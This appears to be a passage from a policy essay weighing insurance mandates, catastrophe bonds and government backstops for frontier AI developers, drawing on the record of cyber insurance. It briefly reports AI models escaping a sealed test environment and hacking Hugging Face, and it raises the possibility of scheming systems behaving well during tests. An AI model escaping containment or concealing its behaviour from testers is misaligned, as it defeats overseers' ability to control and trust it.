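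He thinks insurance can do much less to improve safety where a product injures its own buyers, since customers already punish the maker. He therefore rejects a broad mandate with low coverage limits. He would require a few major developers to insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, ideally through a single specialist mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The rules would bar pure captives, subsidiaries through which developers insure themselves, because they add no outside money or judgment. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored captives.

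Trout and Weil disagree about whether insurers should compete. Weil relies on rival insurers to push premiums towards the true risk, while Trout wants a monopoly so that the insurer can afford to study the risk and can't lose customers by being strict. Trout's argument is stronger for rare events, because competing insurers may go decades without learning whose price was wrong.

Members of a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, which gives them a reason to police each other. But they would also share an interest in lax standards where the harm exceeded the mutual's funds and the public bore the rest. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) nevertheless expect a mutual to enforce standards, review incidents and pool money for safety research.

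Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a mandate. He discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) that he finished the research before joining the company and that it did not fund the work.

### Government as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government provide compulsory insurance for risks that no private insurer could cover. Developers above a threshold of computing power would pay a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk.

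The government would estimate how bad each disaster would be and survey experts, including the developers, about how likely it is. Trout proposes paying respondents through a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, respondents then do best by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. Developers would want to understate the risk, so most respondents would be independent, and the government could ignore a developer's own estimate when setting that developer's fee.

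The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula that favours projects with many backers. Under the standard version, a project's total funding equals the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get no match.

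Trout prefers this fee to Weil's punitive damages. He thinks courts' estimates would vary widely, near misses linked to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and developers might respond by hiring better lawyers. The fee is also charged before any harm occurs and does not depend on a near miss. Weil and Arnold, by contrast, call a tax on AI risk impractical because nobody can feasibly measure the risk in advance. That is hard to reconcile with Weil's later confidence that insurers can price the risk, though his claim covers only the more likely harms.

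The survey is the weak point because experts could all be wrong about an event that has never happened, even if the survey reveals what they sincerely believe. A tenfold error in the probability would mean a tenfold error in the fee. Trout criticizes the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a reactor's power output and so gave operators no reason to take other precautions. In his sample survey question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a given amount of computing power. Fees based on those answers would repeat the mistake unless the survey also covered each developer's precautions.

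### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes that investors put up the money instead, through catastrophe bonds like those insurers use for hurricanes and earthquakes. The developer sets up a separate legal entity, which sells the bonds and holds the investors' money as collateral in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, much like a premium. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the entity releases some or all of the collateral to fund payouts, and the investors lose whatever is released.

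Reti and Weil suggest a coupon of 10% to 14% of the collateral, assuming investors expect to lose 2% a year and demand extra for the uncertainty. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral. They think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

The trigger for a payout could be a court award, a measurable event such as an AI system acquiring resources on its own, or total AI losses across the industry. Court awards are accurate but slow. Measurable events allow quick payment, but someone has to specify in advance which ones indicate a catastrophe. An industry-wide trigger avoids disputes over who was responsible but weakens each developer's incentive to prevent harm.

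The main advantage of a bond is that the money is set aside in advance, so nobody can default on it. Its effect on safety depends on a surcharge tied to an index of each developer's safety practices. Reti and Weil compare this index to a credit rating. If developers chose and paid the raters, the index would have the same flaw that Weil criticizes in licensed verifiers.

### Losses beyond any insurer's capital

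Under all the private designs, the largest losses could exceed what insurers are able to pay. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion and accepts that no private pool could cover an AI catastrophe on that scale. He also accepts that premiums would not reflect the part of a loss that an insurer couldn't pay.

The table applies the designs to the earlier example of a developer worth $100 billion that creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm. The figures are illustrative, with premiums, coupons and fees set equal to expected payouts.

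| Arrangement | Money available for victims | Expected cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Liability plus a $10 billion policy | $110 billion | $110 million |
| Liability plus a $500 million catastrophe bond | $100.5 billion | $100.5 million |
| Liability shared with four equally rich rivals | $500 billion | $100 million |
| Liability capped at $200 billion and fully insured | $200 billion | $200 million |
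| Government cover at an accurate risk-based fee | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

The $500 million precaution from that example would save the developer money only in the last row. An ordinary policy adds little because the developer already has more to lose than the insurer does. For such a firm, the main benefit of a mandate would be inspection rather than extra money.

Weil's first remedy would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and add public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Disclosure would help regulators, but it would be hard to prove that an estimate of a very rare event was false, and an insurer bankrupted by a catastrophe could not pay damages for its error.

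He also suggests that every frontier developer share liability for a catastrophe that one of them causes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) makes a fuller case, arguing that joint liability would lead companies to monitor one another and perhaps form a mutual insurer. Joint liability would provide more money for victims, but as the table shows, it would not raise the expected cost to the company taking the risk, because that company would already lose everything in a catastrophe. Any extra caution would have to come from pressure by its rivals, and Ball warns that sharing safety information can expose competitors to antitrust claims. Weil estimated in an earlier forum comment that joint liability would raise the largest harm developers could pay for by less than a factor of ten.

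His third remedy is a public backstop like the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the federal government shares the cost of extreme terrorism losses up to an annual cap of $100 billion. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) likewise proposes federal reinsurance for losses that exceed compulsory private cover and an industry pool. A backstop would compensate victims, but it would subsidize developers rather than make them more careful unless they paid a price that reflected their own risk.

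Finally, Weil argues that precautions against ordinary losses also reduce catastrophic ones. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and he notes that the same containment failures could lead to something far worse. This is his most persuasive reply, and it gives a mandate some value even if premiums never reflect the risk of extinction. But those precautions don't help with a system that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

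### Insurers' retreat and the bills in Congress

Even the insurable part of the risk is currently hard to insure. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. If a law required $10 billion of cover and insurers offered $300 million, the mandate would amount to a ban until developers or investors supplied the rest. A ban would go much further than slowing some developers down, which Weil accepts high premiums may do.

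Insurers are meanwhile removing AI cover from the general policies of businesses that use AI. Standard forms excluding generative AI from general liability policies have been available since January 2026, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). In April, The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS quotes one insurer's wording that excludes claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose cover for a claim just because the plaintiff alleges that AI was used.

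Approval does not mean that an insurer will use an exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The exclusions mostly affect AI users rather than developers, but they suggest that insurers would not be quick to sell the coverage a mandate required.

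No insurance mandate for frontier developers appears close to becoming US law. Weil wrote in July that the FRONTIER Act would have to be amended to include one. The bill went to House committees that month (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. In October, a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. It is unclear whether either draft would also require developers to carry insurance.

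## Does the record of cyber insurance undercut these proposals?

Insurers have already spent more than two decades trying to price and police a new digital risk. Cyber insurance covers losses from data breaches, attacks that knock a company's systems offline, and ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. These losses include liability to people whose data leaked and the policyholder's own lost business.

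Scholars on both sides of the AI debate cite the cyber insurance market, partly because they use it to answer different questions. Some want to know whether insurers will sell cover for a risk they barely understand. Others want to know whether the cover makes anyone safer, which it can fail to do even when insurers are willing to sell it.

### What people hoped for

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace the growth of cyber insurance to a 2002 California law, the first in the US to make companies report breaches of personal data. People sued when they learned that their data had been stolen, and companies bought insurance to cover the lawsuits. The paper cites a 2015 study that put a breached company's average legal costs at $1.07 million, compared with $990,000 for detecting and investigating the breach.

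Many people expected the market to improve security too. In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would give discounts for safer software. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security held a roundtable on how to help the market grow. Officials and insurers thought insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, reward companies that adopted them, and update their demands at each year's renewal, much faster than a regulator could. Weil makes a very similar case for relying on insurers rather than government experts.

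### What researchers found

In 2019, Woods and Moore checked these predictions in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?* They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and drew on earlier studies, including one in which Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined 235 filings that insurers made with US regulators.

In those filings, 45% of the pricing algorithms did not account for the customer's security. Application forms included only basic questions about technical systems. For larger clients, brokers often replaced the form with a call in which several underwriters asked questions, some of which went unanswered. Underwriters gave discounts for good security overall but could not say what any single safeguard was worth.

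Policies also rarely required customers to keep their systems secure. In one well-known exception, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System because Cottage had left factory default settings in place after stating otherwise on its application. Many in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated the security requirement out of its contract.

This is partly because brokers steered clients towards the least demanding insurers. Brokers usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more from negotiating broad cover than a cheaper policy with conditions attached.

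Woods and Moore also doubt that discounts could change much, because a company usually gains more from its own security than its insurer does. Suppose a company expects $10 million in losses from attacks, of which its insurer would pay $3 million. A safeguard that halves the danger saves the company $3.5 million and the insurer $1.5 million. The company will buy the safeguard without a discount if it costs less than $3.5 million. Even if the insurer passed on its whole saving, the discount would matter only for safeguards costing between $3.5 million and $5 million. An uninsured company would have paid up to $5 million anyway, so the discount only undoes the moral hazard that the policy created. Discounts can lead a company to buy more security than it would uninsured only if the insurer knows something the company doesn't, or if the company is neglecting harm to other people.

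Insurers did much better after an attack, when they supplied lawyers and technical help. All nine underwriters thought these services reduced losses. Shauhin Talesh had earlier reached a similar view from industry conferences, webinars and marketing material, although Woods and Moore point out that in these sources insurers were describing themselves. Tom Baker and Anja Shortland, cited by Lior, interviewed industry insiders and found that insurers became skilled at containing the cost of attacks but largely left security decisions to the customer. Nurse (2023) summarises a study for RUSI, a British defence think tank, based on 53 interviews and two workshops. The study concluded that cyber insurance could encourage better security but did so imperfectly.

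Interviews and filings are good evidence of what insurers do, but they can't show how many attacks insurance prevented. They are therefore better evidence that insurers used their influence weakly than that insurance had no effect.

### Ransomware and NotPetya

In 2019 and 2020, ransomware claims rose far beyond what insurers had expected, and insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many policyholders. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as proof that insurers knew little about the risk.

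Another attack, NotPetya, showed how little some customers knew about their cover. In June 2017 the malware spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion, and Western governments blamed Russia. As Lior recounts, the drug company Merck and the food company Mondelez claimed under general "all risks" policies, and their insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in January 2022, holding that the exclusion covered only official state action. Mondelez settled later that year.

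Merck claimed $1.4 billion and waited more than four years for that first ruling. Businesses relying on policies that don't mention AI could face the same wait. The case also affects how to read the industry's accounts, because the largest cyber losses did not necessarily fall on cyber policies.

### Did tougher insurers reduce losses?

Ransomware seems to have made insurers stricter. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that for two decades customers sought out insurers with the lowest standards and prices, which kept better-informed insurers from using what they knew. Ransomware then gave an opportunity to insurers that could price accurately and push for better security.

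Trout reports that insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying only on a yearly questionnaire. They have also agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password. That requirement looks sensible, since Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, cite an estimate that multi-factor authentication could have prevented four of the six largest data breaches of 2024, each of which had at least 100 million victims.

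Showing that the demands reduced losses is much harder. Trout points out that insurers' loss ratios, meaning claims as a share of premiums, have returned to pre-pandemic levels. But an insurer that pays $70 million in claims on $100 million of premiums can cut its ratio from 70% to 35% by doubling its prices, without preventing any attacks. Excluding the worst risks can also lower the ratio. A convincing test would compare losses at similar companies that did and didn't face the demands.

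Pain and Romanosky, writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, credit insurers with improving customers' security and paying close to 70% of incident costs for the small and medium-sized firms they cover. But they write that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk, partly because they can't see inside customers' systems, and that insurers don't yet fully play their wider role in governing security. Some customers avoid the free preventive services in their policies because they worry that what the insurer learns will raise their premiums.

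The median loss from a cyber incident rose about 15-fold over 15 years, to nearly $3 million. Companies moved much more of their business online in the same period and attackers improved, so the increase doesn't show that insurance failed.

### Four problems that AI may repeat

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff argue that AI insurers will face the same difficulties, and probably worse ones.

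For years companies did not have to report most cyber incidents, so they didn't, and insurers lacked data. Attackers also changed tactics before insurers could learn from the incidents they did hear about. Many AI incidents don't have to be reported either, and victims may never find out that AI was involved, for example when a criminal uses a model to write malware.

Insurers also have trouble assessing each customer. A questionnaire can show that a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so competently, so most cyber insurers base premiums on revenue and industry. A company that improves its security still pays about the same. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be harder to inspect than security practices, and clients and brokers to resist intrusive checks.

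Even an insurer that could inspect everything would need to know which safeguards to demand. Cyber insurers often don't know this, and their claims files may not record which safeguards a customer had when attackers got in. For AI, there is little agreement on safeguards beyond general ideas such as audits and testing.

Cyber insurers already face the kind of simultaneous losses that a shared AI model could cause, because many companies depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers. They have responded by limiting how much cover they sell and excluding some catastrophes, such as attacks by states.

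An insurer in this position can still cut its costs by making its customers harder to sue. In cyber insurance, lawyers supplied by the insurer often direct the investigation of an attack and discourage written findings that plaintiffs could use. Trout agrees, and adds that lawyers sometimes stop investigators from sharing findings even with the policyholder, which then can't learn from the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to act similarly, perhaps while requiring symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

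Trout thinks strict liability would help, because a company gains little by hiding evidence of carelessness if it is liable whether or not it was careless. But the punitive damages Weil proposes would again give lawyers a reason to keep alarming test results out of writing.

Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for risks such as crashes by self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide. There is some evidence that insurers can improve safety when they can watch what customers do. Trout cites a US study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, though the volunteers were already safer than average.

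For other AI risks, Schwarcz and Wolff prefer mandatory reporting and early regulation. They praise S.B. 53, California's September 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report risks and safeguards, and regret that Congress waited until 2022 to pass a general reporting law for cyber incidents. They admit that regulators face many of the same problems as insurers when choosing safeguards or dealing with catastrophes. These shared problems weaken their claim that only regulation is likely to change AI companies' behavior significantly. Regulators can compel disclosure, which insurers can't do on their own, but they don't know any better than insurers which safeguards work.

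### How the proponents read the record

Abraham and Sharkey treat cyber insurance as a success. They describe a thriving $16.6 billion business in the United States alone, which began with small amounts of express cover, as AI insurance is doing now. Schwarcz and Wolff could accept this, because they don't deny that a market will form. If AI insurance repeats the pattern, it may thrive without covering the risks that worry Weil and Trout, since most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude catastrophes.

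Weil cites cyber insurance to show that insurers don't need to wait for loss data before selling cover, and he is right that they sold it early. But the first policies mostly covered breaches of personal data, which state laws required companies to report, so the example also supports Schwarcz and Wolff's case for mandatory reporting. Weil accepts that having money at stake is not enough to make insurers good at judging safety. He thinks they also need adequate capital, compulsory cover and policies that leave the customer with part of the loss. Businesses bought cyber insurance voluntarily, so its record does not directly test a mandate. However, a mandate would not by itself stop companies from shopping for a lenient insurer.

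Lior is less positive about cyber insurance than her general optimism might suggest. She calls it an exception to the rule that insurance helps society adopt new technology safely, and blames three things:

- one attack can cause losses across many companies at once
- inexperienced insurers rushed to sell a separate new product without proper models of the risk
- states carry out attacks that policyholders can't control

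She hopes that experienced insurers will gradually take over, and thinks cyber cover might otherwise merge back into ordinary policies.

But all three causes could apply to frontier AI. Many businesses use the same models, start-ups are already selling separate AI policies, and hostile states could steal or misuse a powerful model. Even if cyber insurance is an exception among the cases Lior considers, it may still be the closest precedent for frontier AI.

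Schwarcz and Wolff also draw the opposite lesson to Lior's from the sale of cyber insurance as a separate product. Lior thinks the separate product attracted insurers who didn't understand the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff worry that AI risk will be spread across so many kinds of policy that no insurer will develop expertise in it. Both views could be right, because a specialist insurer has more reason to learn about a risk but may know nothing about it at the start.

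### Trout's reply

Trout answers Schwarcz and Wolff most directly. He accepts that insurers will struggle to measure how safe each developer is, but argues that crude premiums can still help. If premiums rise with the scale of a company's operations, the company will expand less recklessly, even without a discount for being careful. Insurers can also make safeguards a condition of cover without calculating what each one is worth, as they did with multi-factor authentication.

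The first argument works only if the measure of scale rises with the danger. A premium based on sales or customer numbers would not have reflected the risk of the Hugging Face break-in, which began during testing. The second argument depends on finding AI safeguards as simple and useful as multi-factor authentication, and cyber insurers took about two decades to agree on which safeguards to use.

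Trout also defends insurers' record on pricing. NotPetya caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet cyber insurers' average loss ratio in 2017 was only 32.4%. He concludes that they had successfully priced in such attacks. But Merck's claim alone made up almost half of those losses, and it fell under a general policy. The ratio may have been low because much of the damage was covered by policies other than cyber insurance.

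He attributes the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, when remote work left companies exposed. The pandemic probably contributed, but Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge in ransomware claims began in 2019. In any case, an insurer of frontier AI would need to anticipate side effects of this kind.

Nuclear insurance is better evidence for Trout's case. He writes that by the 1970s, insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report had estimated one in every 20,000. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Insurers can evidently price a rare disaster with few past losses when they know what they are covering. They did badly with terrorism before September 11, 2001, because they had barely considered it. AI catastrophe seems to fall between the two, since people have described many scenarios but nobody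 knows whether the list is complete.

### Insuring a few large developers

Cyber insurers sell many small policies, whereas a mandate for frontier developers would involve perhaps five customers, with policies large enough to pay for inspection. According to Trout, cyber premiums typically run from 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a $1 million policy brings in $500 to $5,000, too little to pay for much expert attention. Insurers told him they might charge frontier developers 6% to 10%, which on a $300 million policy is $18 million to $30 million a year, enough to pay for a permanent team of specialists.

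In cyber insurance, though, being large did not guarantee that a client was closely scrutinized. The large clients in Woods and Moore's study were the ones assessed only by phone. An insurer with five customers would also lose a fifth of its business if one of them objected to an inspection and left.

The record of cyber insurance favours Trout's idea of a single insurer over Weil's idea of competing insurers. Kidnap insurance offers some support, because a small group of insurers dominates that market and Trout credits this with helping them avoid encouraging more kidnappings. By contrast, Shortland's *Insurance as Crime Governance* reports that the highly competitive cyber market failed to build institutions that put the common good first.

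Another difference is that a company hit by a cyberattack bears much of the loss itself, so it already has good reason to protect its systems. A frontier developer could cause far more harm to others than it could pay for, so it has less reason to be careful, and an insurer has more room to improve its precautions. Trout cites studies of pollution that fit this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent spills sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against large ones, such as leaks from storage tanks, seemed to make them more careful. But the insurer can lose no more than its policy limit, and a $10 billion policy would cover 1% of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

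With so few customers, an insurer would also have few accidents to learn from. If each of five developers had a 1 in 100 chance of a serious accident every year, their insurer would wait 20 years on average for the first one, and the technology would have changed many times by then. Testing can supply some of the missing information. Trout notes that insurers can cheaply attack a live AI system to find its weaknesses, which nobody could do with a reactor. He also expects AI to involve fewer intelligent adversaries than cybercrime, unless the systems are scheming against their developers. That exception covers some of the scenarios that most need insuring, and a scheming system might behave well during the tests.

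With five developers as customers, an insurer also has little chance to spread a loss. Cyber insurers that underpriced ransomware could stay in business by raising premiums for thousands of customers. An insurer of frontier developers might go bankrupt before it could correct its prices.
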